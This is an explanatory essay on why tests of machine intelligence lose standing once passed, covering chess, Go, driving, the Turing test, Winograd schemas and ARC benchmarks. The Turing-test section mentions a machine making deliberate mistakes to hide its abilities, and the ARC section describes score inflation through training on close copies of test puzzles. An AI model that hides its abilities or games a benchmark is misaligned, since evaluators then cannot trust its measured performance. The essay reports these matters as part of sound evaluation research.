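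The standard for machine intelligence seems to change partly because different people are describing it. The researchers who said in 1958 that chess was the core of the intellect and the skeptics who said in 1997 that it was mere calculation were mostly different people, so neither group need have changed its mind. As early as the 1980s, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that little remained to be done in AI by the standards Newell and Simon seemed to have held 25 years before. The reviewer thought full success was very unlikely, however, if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

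Some experts set new tests after Deep Blue. In 1999 the computer scientist Susan Epstein wrote that programs now matched or beat the best people at many board games, but that human players also learn, plan, decide how to use limited resources and combine several kinds of knowledge. She proposed three new challenges based on these abilities. They were harder than the earlier tests, but she set them before any machine had met them, and a program could show progress by doing so.

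### Go and object recognition

Many people turned to Go as the next test. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so a search like Deep Blue's soon becomes impossible in Go. In July 1997 *The New York Times* wrote that a computer's defeat of a Go champion would be a sign that AI was beginning to become as good as the real thing. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the newspaper that such a defeat might take a hundred years or longer. McCarthy took Go seriously because he thought that good players mentally divide the board into parts, analyze each one and then work out how they interact. He thought chess programs had managed without this ability only by doing vastly more computation.

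AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, 19 years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it improve by playing against itself. They trained a second network to estimate who was winning. The two networks let AlphaGo ignore most legal moves and search only the promising ones. Murray Campbell, who had helped build Deep Blue, said that board games were "more or less done" and that it was time to move on.

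There was less reason to stop counting Go as a test of intelligence in 2016 than there had been to stop counting chess in 1997. AlphaGo had learned to recognize patterns, which was roughly what people had said a winning program would need. Its method also turned out to be fairly general. By the end of 2017 a successor, AlphaZero, had used one algorithm to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules. But AlphaZero still needed exact rules and millions of practice games.

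Better evidence against Go as a test came later. Researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and found that KataGo often failed to defend a large ring of its stones when an opponent slowly surrounded it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help. A competent human player would have seen the danger, so a program can play Go better than any person without evaluating the board as people do. In that respect, the test measured less than its supporters had believed.

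Object recognition followed a similar course with much less publicity. In the 2002 interview Brooks said that no computer could look around a room and tell a cell phone from a small clock or a piece of sushi. He thought no one knew how to do it, and said the problem was waiting for "an Einstein—or three." By 2015 a vision model had beaten the estimated human score at classifying objects in photographs, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The progress came mostly from large collections of labeled pictures, faster chips and neural networks of a kind researchers had known since the 1980s. Few people today would propose labeling photographs as a test of general intelligence, though Brooks's remark suggests that many of them would have been impressed by it in 2002.

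### What the experiments measured

McCorduck thought the real issue was social. In an essay for the website Edge, she wrote that a generation of Western intellectuals who "took their identity mainly from their intelligence" had resisted the idea of thinking machines, and had since grown too old to do so with any conviction. If she was right about their motive, ordinary people might react the same way when a machine threatens something they value about themselves.

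The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this at Stanford in five studies with 5,111 people. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they got the idea from the reaction to AlphaGo, when people often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. Santoro and Monin started from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups, and asked whether AI had become one of those groups.

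The researchers first drew up a list of 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten of them as shared with AI, including using logic, using language, remembering things and recognizing faces. They expected the other ten, such as having a sense of humor, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love, to seem distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated people as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the others. They evidently thought people were better than computers even at "doing computations," which was one of the shared attributes.

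In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article about an artificial intelligence revolution, and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes.

Three more experiments addressed other explanations. One tested whether people react this way to any nonhuman thing that seems humanlike, and another tested whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and acted accordingly. In the last, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

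An experiment with 400 people in each group will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. With a true difference that small, a randomly chosen reader of the AI article would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the tree article only about 56 percent of the time. A reliable difference in ratings therefore doesn't mean that reading one article greatly changes anyone's idea of human nature.

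Santoro and Monin call their finding the AI effect, but it differs somewhat from Tesler's claim that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Santoro and Monin had expected something similar, that readers of the AI article would downgrade logic and the other shared attributes, but the readers didn't. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they say that participants gave higher ratings only to the attributes they assumed AI lacked. Logic became less important relative to love, but people considered it as essential as before.

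The experiments also took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Many users have since laughed at a chatbot's joke or felt that it had a personality, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to ask people again which attributes they think AI shares. If people now think it shares humor and personality, a new study could test Tesler's claim much more closely by checking whether they rate humor as less essential than people used to.

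*Defending Humankind*, by Kobe Millet and colleagues (2023), found a related prejudice in how people judge art. In four experiments, 1,708 participants saw artworks labeled as made by either a person or an AI. People found the same work less creative and less awe-inspiring when they believed an AI had made it, and the difference was larger among those who considered creativity uniquely human. The quality of the work can't explain the difference, since only the label changed. But some people may reasonably consider an artist's intentions part of what makes a work creative, so the lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake.

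Machines can also have the opposite effect. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill (2024), in *AI-Induced Dehumanization*, found that when people saw machines as having strong social and emotional abilities, they afterward saw actual people as less human. One possible reason for the difference is that Santoro and Monin's participants could still treat feelings and relationships as distinctively human, because they thought machines lacked them. When a machine seems to have feelings, fewer traits seem distinctively human, and some people may conclude that humans are rather like machines.

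All of these participants were members of the public judging what makes people human or how creative a picture is. None of the studies asked AI researchers what counts as intelligence or when AGI will arrive. The findings make it more plausible that a wish to feel special influences the debate, but they can't show that a particular expert dropped a test for that reason.

### When dropping a test is justified

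Probability theory gives a way to separate good reasons from bad ones. Suppose Ana is judging a new system without knowing how it works. Before any test, she gives it a 20 percent chance of being general. She thinks a general system would pass a certain test 95 percent of the time and a narrow one only 5 percent of the time. If the system passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(general | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

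Then she learns that narrow methods pass this test 60 percent of the time. The calculation becomes

P(general | pass) = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 0.28

The system's score and Ana's idea of general intelligence have stayed the same. She went from fairly confident to doubtful only because she changed her estimate of how easily a narrow system can pass. Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in the same way.

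A test that has lost its power in this way can still be useful when a system fails it. With the 60 percent figure, a failure lowers Ana's probability from 20 percent to about 3 percent, because a general system would almost certainly have passed. Similarly, nobody would call a program general because it plays chess well, but if a supposedly general system couldn't learn to play a decent game, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't general.

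The change from 5 to 60 percent needs evidence other than the pass itself. Thompson's experiments with Belle and Pelrine's trick against KataGo provided such evidence. It would be circular for Ana to reason that the test must be easy for narrow systems because the system passed and machines aren't generally intelligent. That reasoning would let her explain away any success.

A pass by itself does justify a little suspicion that the test is easy. Suppose Ana had started with a 10 percent chance that the test was easy, meaning that narrow systems pass it 60 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance that they pass it only 5 percent of the time. After the pass, her probability that the test is easy should rise to about 24 percent, but her probability that the system is general should still rise from 20 percent to 69 percent. Her probability that the system is general should be as low as 28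 percent only if she is certain that the test was easy, and a pass can't make her certain.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence of general intelligence when one system passes them all than when several systems pass one each. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo each won a different game, and none could play the others' games. Suppose a single system passes ten tests, each of which a narrow system has a 60 percent chance of passing. If a narrow system's results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If a general system has a 60 percent chance of passing all ten, Ana's probability that the system is general rises from 20 percent to 96 percent, even though each test alone is weak evidence. Someone who dismisses the tests one at a time will miss this. In practice the tests are seldom independent. A language model may pass ten exams because all ten are written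 and resemble exams in its training data, in which case the ten are little stronger evidence than one.

The mathematics of 2026 is a harder case, because before a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, few people would have expected a system to do that without also being able to do most office work. Patel has a good reason not to treat success in mathematics as showing general ability, because the same kind of system failed at video editing. A critic who dismissed the proof as mere search, without pointing to such a failure, would need evidence about how the model found it.

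People can guard against the temptation to redefine intelligence after a machine passes a test by writing down beforehand how likely a narrow system is to pass and what they would conclude if one did. Benchmark designers can acceptably raise the bar by publishing a harder test while machines still fail it, and François Chollet's ARC puzzles have gone through several such versions. Driving raises the same question of what a narrow system's success would show, since many people once thought driving would require general intelligence.

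### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake and credit a simple program with understanding. This is called the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed and applied a rule attached to the keyword. One kind of rule kept the words after "I am," changed "my" to "your," and put "How long have you been" in front, so "I am tired of my job" became "How long have you been tired of your job?" The program had no information about jobs or tiredness. The user supplied the meaning, and the reply seemed normal because therapists often answer this way.

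Other users besides Weizenbaum's secretary took ELIZA seriously. Weizenbaum later wrote that short exposure to such a program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." Some psychiatrists thought that programs like ELIZA might one day treat patients. Hofstadter, who had made Tesler's theorem famous in 1979, devoted part of a 1995 book to the ELIZA effect, which he considered impossible to eliminate entirely.

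In Ana's calculation, both errors come from misjudging the chance that a simple program would behave so well. A person under the ELIZA effect thinks this chance is 5 percent when it is really 60 percent, ends up 83 percent sure of something that deserves 28 percent, and will expect AGI too early. A person under the AI effect overestimates the same chance and will expect AGI too late. Someone can make both mistakes, for example by dismissing a chess engine as a calculator and then confiding in a chatbot.

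The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" misleads people. It covers chess programs, machine translation, recommendation systems, face matching and language models, and she considers treating them all as one kind of thing part of the marketing pitch. A customer who has read about a success in one area may then trust a product from another. Her warning is fair for products that share little except the label, but it applies less to a single language model that translates, writes programs and proves theorems, because those successes belong to one system.

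The Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, is open to both errors. Scientific American complains that it barely made the news when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test in 2025, and suggests that people in the 1990s would have been astonished. That looks like the AI effect. But the experiment, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also included ELIZA. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. They chose ELIZA 23 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, a far more capable model that had not been told to play a character.

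ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, beat a real person in nearly a quarter of such conversations, so a short chat is weak evidence of intelligence, and there was good reason to be calm about GPT-4.5's result. But GPT-4.5 did far better than ELIZA, so its result still had some value. Jones and Bergen could draw both conclusions because they had also tested a program that everyone knows to be simple. Few of the people who proposed chess, Go or conversation as proof of intelligence had done that, so they had to guess how well a simple program would do.

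## Driving as a test of machine intelligence

Unlike chess programs and chatbots, which are tested under rules set for the occasion, driverless cars carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic, where regulators, insurers and researchers count the crashes. Driving is therefore the best-documented case of a task that people once thought required human judgment and that machines now do at scale.

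### Why driving seemed to need human judgment

In *The new division of labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane (2004) asked which jobs computers would leave to people. They expected computers to take over tasks that people can reduce to rules, and gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of one they can't reduce to rules. The driver sees cars, signals, signs, trees and perhaps a police officer, and has to judge what each is and whether it is a hazard. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce the driver's behavior.

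The US Federal Highway Administration divides a left turn at a yellow light into approaching, slowing down, deciding whether to proceed, entering the intersection and turning. Most of these steps are mechanical, but deciding whether to proceed is hard because the driver, with another car waiting close behind, has to guess whether the oncoming cars will stop.

Some AI researchers suspected that driving was "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could do it only if it had general intelligence. The argument was that drivers keep meeting things they have never seen before, such as a mattress on the highway or a parade. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has said that full self-driving requires solving much of real-world AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory. Theorists have proved that a fast method for any NP-complete problem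 would provide fast methods for all the others, but nobody has proved anything similar about driving.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave another reason to expect difficulty. He observed in 1988 that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, arose because perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and underestimate their difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent and may be simpler than it feels. Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes which problems researchers choose to work on, and doesn't predict which will prove hard. Driving partly supports his objection, since driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020, five years before AI systems first reached gold-medal level at the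 International Mathematical Olympiad.

In essays from 2017, Rodney Brooks described how pedestrians and drivers in his neighborhood use glances, nods and small movements to settle who goes first. He doubted that a driverless car could take part in these social exchanges.

### From the desert to the first robotaxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest without a driver. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck on an embankment after a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's car won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a closed air base, where the vehicles had to cover about 60 miles of streets, obey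 traffic law, and deal with one another and with human drivers. Eleven started and six finished.

This was remarkable progress in under four years, but the air base had no pedestrians, and the six finishers together drove only about 360 miles. Google hired several of the engineers and in 2009 started its own project, now called Waymo. Executives soon began to promise dates for the arrival of self-driving cars.

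| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people riding within five years | Selected Phoenix residents rode from 2017, at first with a safety driver; driverless rides opened to the public in 2020 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | Affordable self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| Ford, 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
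| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Enough Jaguars for a million rides a day by about 2022 | About 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |

Most of these people were selling cars or raising money, so the dates they predicted are poor evidence of what engineers with no financial stake believed. But the companies did spend billions of dollars based on the same expectations.

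Single crashes were also enough to reduce public confidence and shut down companies' programs, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which names two. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

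### Robotaxis in late 2026

By September 2026 Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

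*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites figures from the state's regulator showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, about 357,000 a week and 50 percent more than a year earlier. But the weekly figure was only 8 percent above April's peak, and from July to September the cars had no rider aboard for nearly half their miles. The business also loses money. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), in Fortune, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo therefore hasn't yet shown that it can do even this one job more cheaply than people, as the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence requires.

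The safety evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At its reported rates, its cars had about 182 crashes that injured someone, while average human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries, the figures are about 3 and 58. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so others can repeat the work. A peer-reviewed study by its researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 96 percent fewer intersection crashes and 85 percent fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

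Teoh and his coauthors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They read the reports of hundreds of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. This was needed to make the counts comparable, because companies had to report even a scrape, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports.

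IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rate reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but a rate 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco, but for crashes with injuries. It also adjusts for driving more in the parts of the city where people crash most, which the IIHS researchers did not do. For injury crashes in all cities together, the two analyses found reductions of 82 and 81 percent.

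Insurance claims offer another check, because they don't depend on how anyone interprets crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers did, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent relative to drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features.

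In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort federal crash reports by type. One type was crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the kind of turn that Levy and Murnane wrote about. Such crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes, only 23 to 46 percent as large. If that also holds for Waymo, whose overall crash rate is 68 percent lower than human drivers', its rate of such crashes is roughly 85 to 93 percent lower. The estimate is rough because the language model may have misclassified some crashes, and a check that used only the coded fields did not confirm the difference in every version of the analysis. Jang also doesn't know how many left turns the cars made, and a robotaxi can choose routes that avoid difficult ones.

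However, a low crash rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment. The human average in these comparisons includes people driving drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. A computer with cameras on every side could beat that average largely by paying attention all the time. Deaths are also too rare to compare reliably. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three over Waymo's total mileage.

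Tesla's service is harder to assess because the company has not published the detailed mileage that researchers would need to calculate a crash rate like Waymo's. On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but did not say whether these included miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). In September it had claimed 1 million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas.

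### What remote staff do

Critics say that Waymo's cars don't drive alone, because remote workers help them. According to Waymo, when a car's software is uncertain whether, for example, it may cross a solid line to get around a stopped truck, it sends a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The software keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion.

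Hubbard reports 161,824 such requests in California from July to September, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. If each took a worker ten minutes, 12 people working at a time could handle the state's average load. Cruise's staff intervened far more often, every two and a half to five miles, according to a 2023 *New York Times* report, though the two companies may not have counted the same events.

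The numbers aren't a full answer to the critics, because the cars get help from remote workers in exactly the situations that call for judgment. But a collision usually develops within a second or two, too fast for those workers to study the video and prevent it. So the low crash rate is mostly due to the software, though the workers help the cars reach their destinations. Without that help, a car that couldn't handle a situation would probably stop and block the street, which would be safe for its passenger but useless as a taxi service.

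The objection is stronger if a person steers the car remotely. Jang notes that this would arguably be human driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal data use the same code for both remote steering and remote advice. Cruise filed its driverless crashes under that code, while Waymo reported no operator.

### Whether people changed the standard

If driving were AI-complete, a car that could drive could also translate novels and run an office. In 2004, a computer that turned left through city traffic would have undermined the line Levy and Murnane drew between human and computer work. Waymo's cars now make such turns every day, but hardly anyone cites them as evidence that AGI has arrived. IIHS discusses them as a road-safety technology, and Waymo describes its research methods as an extension of those once used for electronic stability control and automatic braking. Driving has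 lost most of its standing as a test of general intelligence. There are at least three possible explanations, and each is partly right.

Driving may have needed less general ability than people believed. The best evidence is that Waymo opened its service in 2020 with software that could do nothing but drive. Engineers trained networks on recorded driving to recognize objects and predict how they would move, instead of writing down the rules that Levy and Murnane thought nobody could discover. Waymo has since added a model based on Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, but the service was carrying passengers before then.

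Caution seems to replace some of the social understanding Brooks had in mind. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Jang finds that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless vehicle is standing still 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a human-driven one. A car that stops whenever a situation is unclear can avoid hurting people without being able to interpret a nod. If caution explains this record, people were right to stop treating driving as proof of general intelligence, as they were with chess.

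Engineers also made the task easier. The cars carry detailed maps and several kinds of sensors, and they drive only in areas the company has prepared. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the safety record comes entirely from urban roads mapped in advance. The five areas in Waymo's crash comparison get little snow, and the company halted freeway trips for more than two months in 2026. By contrast, a person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in an unfamiliar town and drive there on the first day.

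The industry's scale has separated these abilities since 2014. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under stated conditions, while a Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere a person could, and IIHS says none exists. Someone who has insisted on Level 5 for ten years hasn't changed the standard. But Level 4's limits matter less each year. Waymo took about three years to go from its first public city to its third, and it has since added eleven more. It could hardly have expanded so fast if it had to solve the problem anew in each city.

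The third explanation is that people raised the standard. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, said in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths. Cruise and Uber lost their programs after the kind of crashes that would never lead a city to ban human drivers. This double standard delayed deployment, but it reflects how much risk the public will accept from a company, not whether the car is intelligent. It does little to explain why driving stopped counting as a test of general intelligence, because even a flawless robotaxi couldn't do other jobs, such as accounting.

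### Rare cases and the dates people gave

Getting from DARPA's contest to a large public service took a long time, mainly because serious problems on the road are rare. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so finishing a 60-mile course shows almost nothing about whether a car is as safe as a human driver.

Suppose a prototype handles everything except 1,000 kinds of strange situation, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles and hurts someone. The car will injure someone about once every 10,000 miles, yet it has a better than 99 percent chance of finishing DARPA's course. If engineers fix half of the situations, it will still injure someone every 20,000 miles. To match human drivers, they have to find and fix more than 960 of them. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would encounter fewer than a third of the 1,000 situations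 in a year.

A larger fleet gathers experience faster. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, enough to meet about 96 percent of the kinds of event that each occur on average once every 10 million miles. Kothari reports that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. Engineers also simulate rare events, or corner cases, and *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) surveys methods for finding and generating them. According to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Waymo has argued that a company can't reach full self-driving by gradually improving driver assistance, a route it calls a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and Tesla's cars may still prove it wrong.

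Forecasters who see an AI agent complete an impressive task should therefore ask how often it fails and how much harm a failure does. A programming agent can usually run its code and try again, so it may go from demonstration to wide use much faster than self-driving cars did. AI will probably take longer to reach wide use in work where one mistake can kill someone, such as surgery.

The doubters made large mistakes too. By 2010, six years after Levy and Murnane's book, Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with safety drivers aboard. In January 2018 Brooks correctly predicted that a driverless taxi service in ten large US cities would come no earlier than 2025. But he also predicted that no such service would let riders choose arbitrary pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo offered nearly that to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks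 could answer that the cars still stop at spots the software rates as suitable and get help from people, so whether he was eight years off depends on how strictly one reads the prediction.

Optimistic forecasts were more accurate for first services than for large ones. Brin predicted five years, and it took eight. General Motors predicted a commercial launch in two years, and even a small one took nearly five. Musk predicted a million robotaxis in less than two years, and after more than seven Tesla has about a thousand. Someone forecasting AGI from company announcements could reasonably double the promised time to a first working system, but driving gives no similar multiplier for wide use, because the promises about scale still haven't come true.

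## Benchmarks built to detect general intelligence

Designers of a benchmark for general intelligence can choose tasks that are harder to complete without the ability they want to measure. Driving, by contrast, was a job long before anyone treated it as a test of intelligence, and engineers found ways to make it easier. A benchmark needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. For example, an English vocabulary test has little construct validity as a measure of a Turkish speaker's intelligence, even if the examiner marks it perfectly.

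### The Turing test and Winograd schemas

Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the person from the machine after five minutes. The judges in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment were undergraduates and paid online participants. GPT-4.5 fooled them 73 percent of the time when told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's Llama 3.1 fooled them 56 percent of the time with the same instructions. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 fooled them 36 percent of the time, still above the 30 percent implied by Turing's prediction.

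Few people took this as the arrival of AGI, with good reason. The judges mostly made small talk instead of setting hard problems, so the experiment measured how human a program seemed in casual conversation. Seeming human can even require a machine to hide its abilities. Turing noted that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, or its speed and accuracy would give it away.

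In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that didn't reward deception. It asks what a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after an early example by Terry Winograd. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" means the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which object is meant, so Levesque expected a program to need some knowledge of how objects fit inside one another. His boldest claim was that anything that answered a series of such questions correctly was very probably thinking as people do.

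The best program in the first Winograd Schema Challenge contest, in 2016, scored 58 percent. By 2019, language models trained on WinoGrande, a large collection of similar questions, scored about 90 percent, close to the human score. The WinoGrande paper also found that word associations gave away the answers to some of the older questions. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators," a program can pick the lions because "lions" and "predators" often appear together. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, written in 2022 by two of Levesque's original coauthors with Gary Marcus and others, conceded the test but denied that machines had acquired common sense. The word associations were some independent evidence for that denial, though the original claim for the test had been much bolder.

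### Chollet's definition and the first ARC puzzles

François Chollet argued in 2019 that any test of skill at fixed tasks has this weakness, because developers can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. His definition of intelligence therefore divides what a system achieves by what it was given. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is proportional to the average, over many tasks, of

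G / (P + E)

G is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is what it learned from practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task that is equally unfamiliar to both (G = 1), and both start with one unit of knowledge (P = 1). If one needs 1 unit of experience and the other needs 99, G / (P + E) is 1/2 for the first and 1/100 for the second, so the first is fifty times as intelligent by this measure.

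Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, tries to hold them roughly constant instead. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that the puzzles assume only knowledge that children typically have before the age of four, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Each puzzle gives a few examples, usually about three, of an input grid and the matching output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input, with two attempts. Here is a small made-up puzzle, with numbers for colors and 0 for an empty cell:

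```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
3 0 0    0 0 0     0 4 0    0 0 0     8 0 2    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 0 0 -> 0 4 0     0 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 6    3 0 6     0 4 0    0 4 0     8 0 0    ? ? ?
```

Several rules could explain the first example. Every colored cell could move to the bottom row, or color 3 could always move down two rows. In the second example, the upper 4 moves down only one row and stops on top of the other 4. Both examples fit the rule that colored cells fall until something stops them. The answer to the test therefore has 8s in the middle and bottom cells of the left column and a 2 at the bottom right. Real puzzles can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each follows a different rule, so learning this one doesn't help with the next.

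The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations until one reproduced the examples. Language models did worse, rising from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison 2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which are meant for training. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles had scored 97 and 98 percent.

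Chollet called o3's ARC result surprising and important, and said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating, but he did not call o3 AGI. In 2019 he had written that ARC could measure a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In 2024 the competition's announcement described a solution as being on the critical path to AGI. Neither statement quite implied that a system that passed would be AGI, but readers could easily have expected more from a pass.

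Chollet gave a different criterion in the post that reported o3's score. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Because he published this criterion along with the score, it can serve as a standard set in advance only for models released after o3.

### Why ARC needed new versions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new version kept the grids but required longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or treating a shape as a symbol for something else. A typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version, according to the foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, and at least two of them solved each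 puzzle.

ARC Prize reported that at the end of 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6 percent, and the best system built around such a model scored 54 percent at about $30 a puzzle. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 percent.

By then the foundation had evidence of contamination, which occurs when a model's training includes the test's questions or close copies of them. If a model has seen near copies of 40 of 100 puzzles, solves those from memory, and solves half of the rest, it scores 70 percent, although its success rate on new puzzles is 50 percent. The foundation kept its test puzzles private to prevent this, but found that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the usual ARC colors in its reasoning, correctly writing "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6. The prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, so the model had evidently learned the colors from ARC material in its training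 data.

That doesn't mean Gemini had seen the private puzzles. The foundation suspects a less direct route, in which a developer has a model generate puzzles of the same general kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private puzzles are then no longer unfamiliar to the model. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether developers did this on purpose or how much it raised the scores.

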